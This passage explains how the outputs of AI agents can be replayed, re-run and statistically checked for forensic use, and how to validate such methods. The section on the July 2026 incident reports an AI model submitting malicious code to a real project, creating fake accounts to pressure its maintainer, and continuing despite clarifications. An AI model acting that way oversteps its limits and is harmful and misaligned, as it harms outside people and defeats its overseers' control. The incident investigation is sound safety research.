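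BlockLock, from Qi and colleagues, fixes the shape of the batch only for the protected request. Other requests can share the batch if they are padded to a set length. The researchers ran each protected request ten times alongside different requests. BlockLock raised the share of identical pairs of answers from 52.59% under ordinary batching to 100%. On standard benchmarks, its main version took 0.5% to 0.8% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a common AI toolkit, and 5.4% to 6.9% longer in vLLM. The overhead reached 43.5% for one group of code-editing requests.

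BlockLock's guarantee applies only while the hardware, software and batch size remain the same. Qi and colleagues have not tested BlockLock on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include many of the largest open-weight models. CoRun's guarantee also no longer applies if the chip, software version, number format or number of GPUs sharing the model changes.

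### EigenAI and different chips

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in which outsiders can challenge an answer by running the request again. An operator whose answer doesn't match loses money deposited in advance, so an honest operator needs to be sure that a rerun will produce the same bits. Each request specifies the software package, driver version, GPU type and seed. The matrix multiplication routines run at 95% to 98% of normal speed on recent NVIDIA chips.

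The researchers tested 1,000 prompts on two separate machines with H100 GPUs. For each run, they hashed the prompt, logits and tokens together. All the hashes matched across 10,000 runs. During testing, faulty memory had caused some outputs to vary, which the researchers dealt with by turning on the hardware's error correction.

None of the hashes matched between an H100 and an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, even though the logits differed by only about 10⁻⁷. Because the hashes included the logits, they don't show how often the text changed. With differences that small, much of the text may have been the same. An examiner who wants to know whether two chips produce the same text should hash the text separately.

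The number of GPUs can also affect the output. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, attributes differing outputs to the way servers split a model's calculations across several GPUs. However, Alves and colleagues got matching hashes with different numbers of GPUs, so the effect depends on how the software divides the work.

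Two programs can also give different results even if each is perfectly consistent. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from variation within one program. The results of the two browser-history tools differed in a similar way. In ISO/IEC's terms, the deterministic modes offer repeatability in a fixed environment but not bit-for-bit reproducibility in a different one.

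### What changes outside the model

All these methods make the computation repeatable, but an agent's run depends on more than that. If the provider has retired the March model, the expert cannot run it in November. If somebody has edited the supplier's price list, the agent will read different text and may give a different amount, even if the model is deterministic. A live website can change between two runs a minute apart. Row 88 of the spreadsheet was empty when the agent first reached it and now contains £7,140.

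An EigenAI request can include a hash that covers outside documents and tool results. The hash would reveal that a price list had changed, for example, but it would not restore the old one.

As with the 200 smudged digits, small chances of a difference add up over an agent's run. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and each has a 0.99 probability of repeating exactly, given that all the earlier ones did. The probability that the whole run repeats is

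0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

or about 61%. For the 401 tool calls in the invoice run, it is 0.99⁴⁰¹, or less than 2%. To have a 90% chance of repeating all 401, each call would need a probability of about 0.9997.

The assumed 0.99 is plausible. In the function-calling test by Qi and colleagues, 186 of 188 calls (98.9%) stayed the same when the batch changed. That test covered only one source of variation, and its requests were not steps in a single job, so it gives only a rough idea of the rate for a real agent.

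Two runs can produce different event logs and still reach the same total. If the agent writes "opening scan 12" on one run and "now opening scan 12" on the next, the logs differ, but all 200 amounts may agree.

### Who can repeat a run exactly

Exact repetition is realistic for someone who has the model's weights and controls the machine. A forensic laboratory that runs an open-weight model on its own GPU can record the software versions, settings and seed, and turn on a deterministic mode. It could also process one request at a time so that other requests don't affect the output. Either way, it should repeat some requests before relying on the setup, because the H100 in the BlockLock tests gave varying answers even with a single request. Deterministic mode is slower, but this hardly matters at a laboratory's scale. With the 62% slowdown that Thinking Machines Lab measured, a ten-minute job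 would take about 16 minutes.

The laboratory has to turn on the deterministic mode before the original run. If it used normal mode in March and switched in November, the November runs would match one another but not necessarily the March output. To recreate the March arithmetic, the laboratory would need to know the size and shape of every batch, which ordinary event logs don't record.

An independent expert also needs the same weights, software and type of GPU as the laboratory. She can then expect identical text and can confirm it with a single comparison of hashes. With a different GPU, she may well get the same amounts, but the text might not be identical bit for bit.

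Customers of a hosted model usually can't do any of this. They can set the temperature to zero and perhaps supply a seed, but they don't choose the batch or the chip. In a study by Atıl and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues, the output of every hosted model tested varied at settings meant to be deterministic. The provider could offer exact repetition if it ran a deterministic mode and kept the old weights, and EigenAI was designed to sell such a service. The building firm has only an ordinary account with its provider, so neither it nor the client's expert can expect to repeat the March run bit for bit.

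## Checking a result by replay and re-run

An expert who can't repeat the March run bit for bit can still test the record of it. She can replay the run, stepping through it and feeding the recorded model outputs and tool results back in, without using a model. She can also re-run it, having a model produce new output from the same recorded input. With a trusted copy of the model, one re-run can show whether the recorded text plausibly came from it. If she has only an ordinary account, she can re-run the request many times and count how often a mistake occurs.

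### Replaying the invoice run

To replay the invoice run, the examiner installs the version of the agent program whose hash is in the log and gives it a blank copy of the spreadsheet. Whenever the program would contact the model, she supplies the recorded reply instead. At call 176, that reply is the proposal to write 7140.00 in cell C88, so the program does so in the copy. When the program would send the email, she supplies the recorded result instead, so nobody receives the email twice.

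She then adds up the figures in the copy. If they come to £418,260, the logged actions account for the whole amount, and she can look for a misread invoice or a double entry. If they come to £412,860, something outside the log added £5,400 before the email went out. An employee may have edited the spreadsheet, or the agent may have used a tool that the recorder didn't cover.

A replay should give the same result every time because the model's replies are fixed and ordinary software carries out the remaining steps. In their OpenClaw experiments, Gruber and Hilgert found that configuration files, credential stores and folder layouts stayed the same from run to run, while the model's text and choice of tools varied.

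The examiner has to decide which tool results to take from the log. She can't fetch a web page as it was in March, so she has to use the recorded text. But she should redo the spreadsheet writes on the copy, because a replay that only repeats "write successful" from the log doesn't test whether the write succeeded.

A replay can't show how the model would behave next time. The £7,140 appears in every replay, whether the model would give that answer nearly always or once in a thousand attempts. A replay also can't show that the model ever gave that answer. If somebody changed the reply before the log was anchored, the program will process the forged reply just as it would a real one.

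### Token-DiFR

Testing where the reply came from requires a re-run that tolerates small rounding differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Token-DiFR ("Token-Divergence-From-Reference"). The paper calls it a "replay", but it is a re-run in the sense used here because the model calculates its logits afresh.

The method relies on a way of sampling that vLLM and most other modern serving programs use. The software adds random noise to the logit of every token and picks the token with the highest total. This gives each token the same probability as an ordinary random draw would. For token i, the total is

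zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the logit, T the temperature and gᵢ the noise, which the seed determines. An examiner who has the seed can therefore recreate the noise exactly. The check then has five steps:

1. The provider generates the answer as usual with a known seed, and keeps the input and the output tokens.
2. The examiner feeds the whole text, input and output together, through a trusted copy of the model. This gives her the logits at every position in a single pass.
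3. She recreates the noise from the seed and finds the token with the highest total at each position.
4. The score for that position is the highest total minus the total of the recorded token, so it is zero if they are the same token. She caps very large scores so that a few of them can't dominate.
5. She averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold. She sets the threshold beforehand from honest runs on trusted hardware, so that ordinary rounding stays below it.

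Suppose the model was choosing the first digit of the amount on scan 88 at a temperature of 1, and only two digits were plausible.

| Token | Logit | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| "7" | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

From the logits alone, "7" has a probability of only about 5%, but with this seed it has the highest total and is selected. The score is zero if the log contains "7" and 0.3 if it contains "1". Rounding can change the selection only when two totals are nearly equal, so mismatches caused by rounding usually have small scores.

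Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with public weights on 2,000 chat prompts. When the provider used the advertised set-up, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. They also tried to detect dishonest or faulty set-ups, including a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, which a provider might use to save money. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. The middle column is the probability that text from the compressed model gets a higher average score than honest text. The last column is a stricter version of this measure, counting only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. In both columns, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

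| Tokens checked | Detection of 4-bit compression | With under 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.547 |
| 30 | 0.867 | 0.607 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The 0.999 in the middle column is the headline result, near-perfect detection within 300 tokens. An examiner whose report may lead to an accusation of fraud should use the last column instead and check closer to 1,000 tokens.

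The method needs this many tokens because a slightly wrong set-up still produces the right token often in more than 95% of positions. It therefore provides little evidence about £7,140 alone, which is only a few tokens long. If the agent wrote 20 tokens per call, the invoice run would contain 8,020 tokens, plenty to check the whole run. Smaller deviations can be harder to detect. A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to detect on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from several kinds of GPU, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the examiner's hardware matched the provider's.

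One strange token is weak evidence of tampering. Serving software usually excludes very unlikely tokens before sampling, and the examiner applies the same filter. But in runs of Llama 3.1 8B without tampering, small numerical differences put about 4 tokens in 10,000 outside this filter. At that rate, a run of 8,020 tokens would contain about three such tokens even if nobody had tampered with it. A hash chain is a much better way to detect a one-digit edit.

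### What the verifier must have

To use Token-DiFR, the examiner needs the model's weights, the number format, the temperature and filters, the seed, the exact input and the code that turns the seed into noise. She also needs the honest runs to set the threshold. The building firm's provider keeps its weights secret, so only the provider, or someone it gives access to, could run the check. If the model were open-weight, the client's expert could run it herself, provided the firm had logged the seed and settings. The Agent Flight Recorder's eight fields don't include them.

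At a temperature of zero there is no noise, so the examiner doesn't need the seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this to check five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores were consistent with the nearly full precision it advertised, and SiliconFlow's with its advertised 8-bit version. The other three diverged more. Two of them put an older standard text around each prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. A high divergence score therefore shows that the set-up differed from the examiner's, but not that the provider cheated. A low score at temperature zero isn't conclusive, since a dishonest provider could use the full model only for requests at temperature zero.

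At temperatures above zero, an examiner without the seed can only measure how probable the text is under the trusted model, which is easier to fool. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a compressed model's temperature until its text was, on average, as probable as the uncompressed model's, and detection fell almost to chance. Token-DiFR still detected the compression, because a fixed seed leaves very few acceptable tokens at each position.

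But the firm could choose the seed dishonestly. If one seed in 20 leads the model to write a convenient amount, the firm can try about 20 seeds, keep the run it likes and pass the check. The two sides should therefore agree in advance how the software will choose the seed, and the log should include every attempt.

For very short answers, Karvonen and colleagues propose a related check, Activation-DiFR. The provider saves a small numerical fingerprint of the model's internal calculations for some or all tokens, and the examiner recalculates it on her copy of the model. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with a score of 0.9997, or 0.985 under the stricter measure. This could work for a single invoice amount, but the provider has to save the fingerprints during the original run. A matching fingerprint also shows only that the right model processed the text,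 so somebody could type £7,140 by hand, pass it through the model and get a valid fingerprint.

### Counting re-runs

An expert with an ordinary account can still estimate how often the model misreads scan 88. She sends the saved context window for that invoice n times, using the settings from March. If k of the runs give £7,140 in any format, she estimates the rate as k/n.

If 6 of 60 re-runs give £7,140, the estimate is 10%. It could easily have been higher or lower by chance, so she should also give an interval. A standard one is the Wilson interval:

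(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With k = 6 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 5% to 20%. The misreading is clearly not a one-off, but the expert can't say whether it happens one time in 20 or one time in five.

Sometimes all the re-runs agree. Suppose that all 60 give £7,140. The model may still give another amount occasionally, and the question is how often it could do so without showing up in 60 attempts. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the p for which this chance is only 5%:

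(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For 60 runs, this gives 3/60, or 5%, compared with an exact value of 4.9%. She would need about 300 re-runs to get the limit below 1%, and about 3,000 to get it below 0.1%.

These formulas assume that the runs are independent. If she uses the same seed on a deterministic server, or if the provider stores the first answer and returns it again, she gets 60 copies of a single result and the limit means nothing. If the provider has changed the model since March, the rate applies to the new model rather than the original.

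The expert should also decide beforehand when to stop re-running the test, because if she continues until the count suits her client, she can produce a misleading rate without falsifying anything. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) offers an open-source tool, optstop, that continues a language model test while an estimate is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

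### OpenClaw's reminder

Counting is harder when an agent can do the same job in several ways. Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder while keeping conditions as constant as they could. It sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md, a file of tasks the agent goes through periodically. An examiner who looked only for scheduled jobs might conclude that nobody had asked for a reminder.

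They attribute such differences to random sampling, small changes in the context window that OpenClaw assembles, and outside services that return different results at different times.

A replay removes all three sources of variation because it uses the recorded outputs and results. If the expert re-runs one model call from a saved context window, only sampling and the server's rounding effects remain. If she restarts the whole agent, all three can affect the result. She should state which she did, because the error rates may be very different. A model might misread scan 88 in 2% of re-runs from the saved window, but in half of the complete runs if the agent often opens a misleading price list first.

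She also has to choose what counts as the same outcome. In most disputes about a reminder, it is enough that the agent set one for the right time. But if the dispute is about who edited HEARTBEAT.md, the difference between the two methods is central.

### The July 2026 incident

After a serious incident, investigators may want to know what would have happened if the agent had received different information. They can find out by changing the recorded input and re-running the model from there. UK AISI did this after an incident in its tests of AI models' hacking abilities. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on 28 July 2026. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to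 pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Assuming the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 35%.

During the main attack, the model described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. A replay would reproduce those words but wouldn't show whether that supposed belief caused the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by changing the information the model had. They started from a summary of the session just before the model submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real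 person outside the exercise. Another AI model simulated the tool results, and nothing reached the internet. They ran each of nine versions 25 times.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, so by the 3/n rule its rate of stopping is below about 12%. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs (interval 4% to 30%). When they asked it directly, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have stopped many of the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", settling on whatever let it finish the task.

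The 25 out of 25 doesn't measure how likely Mythos 5 would be to attack somebody if it started the task again, because all of these runs began when the model was already about to submit the code. The 9 out of 43 came from complete runs. None of these partial runs was an exact re-run, since even the version without clarifications used the reworded summary and invented tool results. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

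They also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was more general. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. GPT-5.5 never did in 500 runs, five for each scenario. The 3/n rule would put its rate below 0.6%, but only if all 500 runs were independent. If the five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the limit would be 3%.

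### When a re-run disagrees with the record

Suppose the log contains £7,140 for scan 88, but all 60 of the expert's re-runs give £1,740. She might suspect that somebody forged the log. However, she chose scan 88 because its row was wrong, and a rare mistake is quite likely to turn up somewhere in a long job. If the model misreads each invoice 1% of the time, the chance of at least one misreading in 200 invoices is

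1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If a model misreads an invoice in 1% of attempts, the chance that 60 re-runs all read it correctly is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. A real mistake would therefore fail to recur in more than half of such tests. It may also fail to recur because the provider has changed the model or the saved context window is incomplete.

She can conclude from the 60 re-runs that the misreading is uncommon under the conditions she tested. She needs the hash chain, its anchor or a signed statement from the provider as evidence that the log is genuine. Token-DiFR can also help if she has the weights and the March seed. With that seed, the trusted copy in the two-digit example would also produce "7", even though the model writes "1" about 95% of the time.

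### When a re-run agrees

If all 60 re-runs give £7,140, the model reads the scan that way consistently, but the invoice may still be for £1,740. The runs use the same weights, scan and context window, so they can all make the same mistake. Sixty people independently reading the same figure from the scan would be much better evidence.

Agreement between a re-run and the log is also weak evidence that the log is genuine, because a forger could run the model first and copy its usual answer.

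Accuracy tests run before the firm used the model could show how often it misreads invoices, but somebody has to look at scan 88 to find out whether it misread this one.

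## Validation and error rates in place of exact repetition

Forensic laboratories test a method on material with known answers before they rely on it. They need to because many of their methods depend on human judgement, which, like the output of AI tools, doesn't repeat exactly. Researchers have measured how much that judgement varies, and their results are a fairer comparison for AI tools than the bit-for-bit match of a disk copy.

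### One hard drive, 53 examiners

Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror tested digital forensic examiners in 2021. They recruited 53 people from eight countries, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*. Berney-Edwards writes in *Are Digital Forensics Experts prone to bias?* that all of them examined the same hard drive. Examiners received different background information, except for a control group that received none. The Justice Gap reports that examiners recorded the fewest traces when the information suggested innocence and the most when it suggested guilt.

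Bastian, in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*, also reports low consistency between the examiners in which traces they noticed, how they interpreted them and what they concluded.

Some disagreement between examiners is harmless. The draft of NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques*, a review by the US standards institute, points out that two examiners may find different information and both be correct. If one finds an email about a theft and the other finds a chat message about it, they have probably reached the same answer. But an examiner who overlooks a file because somebody told her the suspect was innocent has made an error.

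### Fingerprint examiners seven months later

Sunde and Dror compared examiners with one another. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, also compared examiners' decisions with their own earlier ones. They gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that the examiner had judged about seven months earlier, without saying that the pairs were repeats. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger.

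The examiners repeated 89.1% of their correct identifications. Of the 265 identifications in that group, 236 stayed the same, 20 became "no conclusion" and nine became exclusions, which were wrong. Agreement depended heavily on how difficult the examiner had found the comparison:

| Difficulty, as rated by the examiner | Same examiner repeated the identification | Another examiner reproduced it |
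|---|---|---|
| Obvious, easy or medium | 92% | 85% |
| Difficult or very difficult | 69% | 55% |

Most of the variation came from borderline prints, much as a model's reading varies most on smudged digits.

The retest also suggests that a second check catches more errors when a different examiner does it. Examiners looked again at 226 pairs they had wrongly excluded the first time and repeated the mistake on 68 of them (30.1%). Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have made the same mistake on only about 19%. These examiners had wrongly excluded 8.8% of matching pairs. Checking every exclusion would have reduced that rate to about 2.7% if the same examiner did the check, and to about 1.7% if another examiner did it without knowing the first result.

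### Digital examiners and known answers

Ulery and colleagues used a black-box design, which measures whether examiners' answers are right without considering how they reached them. At NIST, Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues (2022) used the same design for digital evidence in *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners*. Volunteers downloaded a copy of a phone or a hard drive from a mock case and answered 24 multiple-choice questions, any of which they could skip. The 77 people who completed the phone test averaged about 19 correct answers, the 102 who completed the hard drive test averaged about 18.5, and nobody got all 24 right.

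Some mistakes were very common. For one question, participants had to say when a Korean word-processor document on the drive was last modified, if there was one. Only 31 of the 102 answered correctly, and 56 answered wrongly. The drive contained a system file that programs use to recognise document types, and most commercial forensic tools reported it as a Korean document. Two examiners using different tools could therefore have agreed on a false finding.

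The averages are not an error rate for the profession. Guttman and colleagues deliberately avoided setting one, and fewer than a quarter of registrants submitted results. Participants also knew from the test what to look for, which made their task easier than noticing it unprompted.

Even a good error rate for a profession may not apply to the expert in court. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons, and the estimated rate of false matches for bullets was 0.656%. But 80% of the examiners made no errors on bullets, and a small number made most of the errors. Proficiency tests, which test individual examiners on material with known answers, are meant to identify such examiners.

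### The Regulator's ten steps

Validation applies to a method as a whole, including the software, its settings and the person's part in the work. The UK Forensic Science Regulator's *Method validation in digital forensics*, last updated in July 2024, defines it as providing objective evidence that a method is fit for the specific purpose intended. Its ten steps could apply to a laboratory that wants a model to read invoices:

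1. **Determine the requirements.** The laboratory decides that the model must read the amount payable on printed invoices from British suppliers. Handwritten invoices are outside the purpose.
2. **Review the requirements.** It checks them with the people who will rely on the result. They may need the amounts to be right but have no use for the dates.
3. **Assess the risks.** The model could miss an invoice, misread a digit, invent an amount or enter one twice.
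4. **Set the acceptance criteria.** The laboratory might require evidence that the model misreads fewer than 1% of amounts.
5. **Write the plan.** It lists the software versions, test invoices and expected answers. The invoices should resemble real ones and include hard cases, such as smudged scans and pages with two totals.
6. **Run the tests and record the outcomes.** The guidance warns that testing should not normally be limited to a single event, and suggests running the same equipment on the same data at different times.
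7. **Compare the results with the criteria.** After a failure, the laboratory can reconsider whether the requirement is essential, add a check, or change the method and validate it again.
8. **Write the report.** This includes the method's limitations and any conditions on its use.
9. **Issue a statement of completion.** The laboratory has to do this itself. It can review the vendor's test data, but a vendor's statement that the method is valid is not enough.
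10. **Plan the introduction.** Staff need training, and the method needs continuing quality checks.

For the third step, *SOLVE IT* (Hargreaves, van Beek and Casey, 2025) catalogues forensic techniques, the known weaknesses of each, and ways to reduce those weaknesses.

By the 3/n rule, the model would have to read about 300 test invoices without a mistake to meet the 1% criterion at 95% confidence. These must be different invoices with known amounts, because 300 more readings of scan 88 would not test the model on the other suppliers' invoices.

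A method that passes validation can still make mistakes. At a 1% error rate, it would get about two invoices wrong in a job of 200. The guidance advises against requiring 100% success except on a specially designed data set, and favours building simple checks into the method. For example, a person might read every invoice above £5,000. The laboratory then validates the model and the check together.

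The instructions to the model are also part of the method, and they may contain background information like that in Sunde and Dror's experiment. *Scout* (Murtuza, 2025) describes a prototype that used language models to decide which evidence files an investigator should read first. Giving the models more context about the investigation often improved the results. Context could also bias them, and a laboratory can check for this by repeating Sunde and Dror's experiment on the model. It can run the same files with instructions that suggest guilt, innocence or nothing at all, and compare what the model finds. It couldn't try all three versions on the same person, because that person would remember the files.

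### What an update changes

Under the Regulator's guidance, a laboratory should assess the risk of a new software version and usually test whatever changed. If the change is significant, the laboratory may have to validate the whole method again. Even a small update can alter the output format and cause problems in a later step.

When a vendor fixes the date search in ordinary software, it can say that it changed nothing else, and the laboratory can concentrate on testing dates. Retraining a model adjusts numbers that affect all its work. A version that reads handwriting better might read smudged sevens worse, and the vendor might not mention this in the release notes. The laboratory therefore has to rerun all the test invoices. This takes fairly little work if it has kept the scans and the right answers, as the guidance requires.

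Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, explain why old results don't simply carry over. Validity belongs to a defined method that others can apply, and accurate results alone don't establish it. They criticise fingerprint examination because examiners follow no standard method and their error rates describe a mixture of unknown strategies. A laboratory has a better-defined method than fingerprint examiners if it runs one open-weight model with fixed instructions and settings, but not if it uses whichever model its provider currently offers.

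The provider may also change the model without telling anyone. The guidance recommends continued testing for drift in performance, but a small monthly test will miss many changes. Suppose the laboratory has the model read 100 invoices a month and investigates if it gets four or more wrong. At the original error rate of 1%, the test would give a false alarm in about 2% of months. If an update triples the error rate to 3%, the first monthly test has only about a 35% chance of detecting it. With 1,000 invoices and a suitable threshold, the laboratory would almost certainly notice the increase.

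### A second opinion from the same model

Blind checking works well for fingerprints partly because the second examiner has different habits and skills from the first. But a second copy of the same AI model is likely to make mistakes on the same invoices as the first copy.

How much a second reading helps depends on how the mistakes are spread across invoices. If invoice i has a probability pᵢ of being misread, the error rate for one reading is the average of pᵢ. If two readings are independent for any given invoice and a misreading always gives the same wrong amount, the proportion of invoices that both readings get wrong is the average of pᵢ². The table compares three models with the same overall error rate.

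| How the mistakes are spread | Wrong on one reading | Wrong on both readings | Expected mistakes left in 200 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every invoice has a 1% chance | 1% | 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 2% of invoices have a 50% chance | 1% | 0.5% | 1 |
| The model always misreads 1% of invoices | 1% | 1% | 2 |

In the first case, the second reading catches nearly everything, and in the third it catches nothing. An error rate from single readings can't distinguish between these cases, so the laboratory should have the model read each test invoice at least twice and count how often it repeats a mistake. The fingerprint examiners were in between, since they repeated 30.1% of their wrong exclusions. A model in a deterministic mode belongs in the last row, because it repeats all its mistakes.

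Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, distinguish between comparing a model's answers with each other and comparing them with other models' answers. Using another model is usually the better choice, but companies train their models on much of the same public text and may use similar image-reading components. The Korean document misled most commercial forensic tools, even though different companies made them. The laboratory can run both models on its test invoices to measure how often they make the same errors. If each model misreads 1% of the invoices and they always fail on the same ones, the second model adds no protection.

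A fault in a popular model can affect every laboratory that uses it, whereas a careless firearms examiner affects only her own cases. But once somebody finds the fault, all of those laboratories know which cases to reopen.

### Testing a model on a 13-gigabyte phone image

Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, tested GPT-4 on a copy of a Samsung phone from public forensic competitions in 2021 and 2022. The 13-gigabyte copy contained data from 61 apps, in 2,864 databases with 5,870 tables. The researchers exported the tables as text and sampled every sixth row. They had the model extract items such as email addresses, phone numbers and search terms, and give each a confidence score from 1 to 10. They compared the results with the competition solutions and with expert analysis.

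The model produced 42 items of potential evidence from 2,000 rows, and 40 were correct (95.24%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 84% to 99%). The true uncertainty is probably greater because all the data came from one phone. After merging related items, the system drew 72 connections between them, of which 68 were correct. One of the four errors linked an email address to a Twitter account merely because the two appeared together.

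Khatiwala and colleagues also report that the system found 100% of the relevant evidence, but they calculated this figure, 40 / (40 + 0), by assuming that the system missed nothing. A search of a sample of rows can't show that the rest of the phone contained nothing relevant. They also report no repeated runs, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have found the same 42 items again.

The system does make its output easy to check. Each item has an identifier made from a hash of the device, file path and database name, followed by the table and row number. An examiner can use this identifier to go directly to the source row. But the hash doesn't cover the row's contents, so the identifier would stay the same if somebody changed those contents.

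Checking the source is particularly important here because the researchers told the model to correct inconsistencies and remove stray characters. In one of the paper's examples, the database contains heisenbergercarro@gmail.com, but the cleaned-up version is heisenbergcarro@gmail.com, with a confidence score of 10, the highest possible. The difference may be a typing error, since the paper spells the address both ways elsewhere. But if the model dropped the two letters, it gave the investigator a different person's address.

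### Complete reports and consistent mistakes

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, used a better test for omitted and invented facts. They had three models, including Gemini and Llama, write reports on two phone cases. The first was a public Android data set with 27 facts that belonged in the report. The second was a physical LG phone with no such facts, which tested whether a model can report that it found nothing. The researchers split the six reports into 612 claims and checked each claim and its citation against records that people had reviewed beforehand.

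All three models found all 27 facts in the public case, but Das and colleagues conclude that finding every fact does not guarantee that each claim is supported or that each citation is valid. A report can contain all the right facts and also some wrong ones, so a laboratory has to measure both missed facts and false ones.

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models on a related security task, analyzing reports about cyberattacks. When the models extracted facts from the text, the 95% range across repeated runs was never wider than two percentage points, but consistent results were not always accurate. A fine-tuned Gemini model extracted the names of attack campaigns with a precision between 58% and 60%, so in almost every run, about four in ten of the names it extracted were wrong.

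Results may vary more on longer and more open tasks. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) had several models look for a known flaw in website plugins three times under the same conditions. None gave fully consistent results, though Gemini came close. Claude found more flaws than Gemini but was less consistent, so choosing the most repeatable model would have meant missing some.

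*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found relatively little variation between runs when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet analysed security incidents. It also lists made-up answers and superficial investigation among the models' failures. For example, weaker models identified an attacker by picking the address that had sent the most traffic, while stronger ones looked for the pattern of a scan. Picking the busiest address gives the same answer every time, but that answer is wrong whenever the attacker used a different address.

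GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are years behind the best models of late 2026, so their scores probably understate what a laboratory could get now. Even so, those scores can't replace the laboratory's own tests. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), which reviews AI for police responding to cyber incidents, warns that a high benchmark score may not show how a model performs on varied real-world input. A model may also have been trained on the published solutions to public test cases, so a laboratory should keep some of its test material private.

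### Is AI held to a stricter standard?

In *We're holding AI to a standard to which we've never held humans*, Brandon Epstein, a former detective who works for the forensic software vendor Magnet Forensics, argues that critics of AI apply a double standard. Nobody expects two investigators to find identical evidence in a complex case, he writes, yet courts trust their opinions despite bias, burnout and the volume of data. He adds that lawyers ask human experts about their training only in general terms, while questions about AI cover source code and training data in detail.

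A laboratory that accepts fingerprint examiners who repeat 89.1% of their identifications has no good reason to reject an AI model because its wording changes between runs. If the model reads invoices, the laboratory should measure how often it gets the amounts wrong.

He is less convincing on the evidence about people. He writes that "there is simply no research or testing" on how accurately and completely humans find relevant data. But Guttman and colleagues tested accuracy in 2022, and Sunde and Dror counted the traces that examiners recorded in 2021. There is little research on completeness, and neither study produced an error rate for real casework, but both show that people can be tested. His comparison of training is also doubtful, because the developers of most proprietary models don't publish their training data.

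A bigger problem is that the two standards apply to different roles. An examiner who uses judgement can explain her reasoning under questioning, and a colleague can review her work independently. Forensic software can't be questioned, so laboratories test it thoroughly before using it. If a vendor wants courts to tolerate inconsistency in a model as they do in people, the model also needs something to replace the questioning and independent review. If people are unreliable, that is a reason to check them more carefully. Sunde and Dror concluded from their own results that digital forensics has a serious and urgent need for quality assurance.

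Epstein wants developers to measure error rates on known data sets and keep people at the centre of investigations. His company sells forensic software, which gives it an interest in wider use of AI, but laboratories can act on his proposal without trusting the company.

### Can the examiner delegate the checking?

In the abstract of their working session at DFRWS USA, a digital forensics conference, Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) write that examiners have a "non-delegable" duty to evaluate and validate results. They say an examiner can't accept a model's output without checking it, or leave a lawyer or judge to work out whether it is reliable. They see uses for AI in finding leads, sorting documents and helping with code, but not in deciding whether a picture shows a child.

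This fits most of Epstein's argument and the Regulator's refusal to accept a vendor's statement as proof. But the duty is much easier to perform for what a model finds than for what it misses. An examiner could compare GPT-4's 42 items with their source rows in an afternoon. To confirm that the model had missed nothing in 5,870 tables, she would have to search them herself, which is the work she had hoped to avoid.

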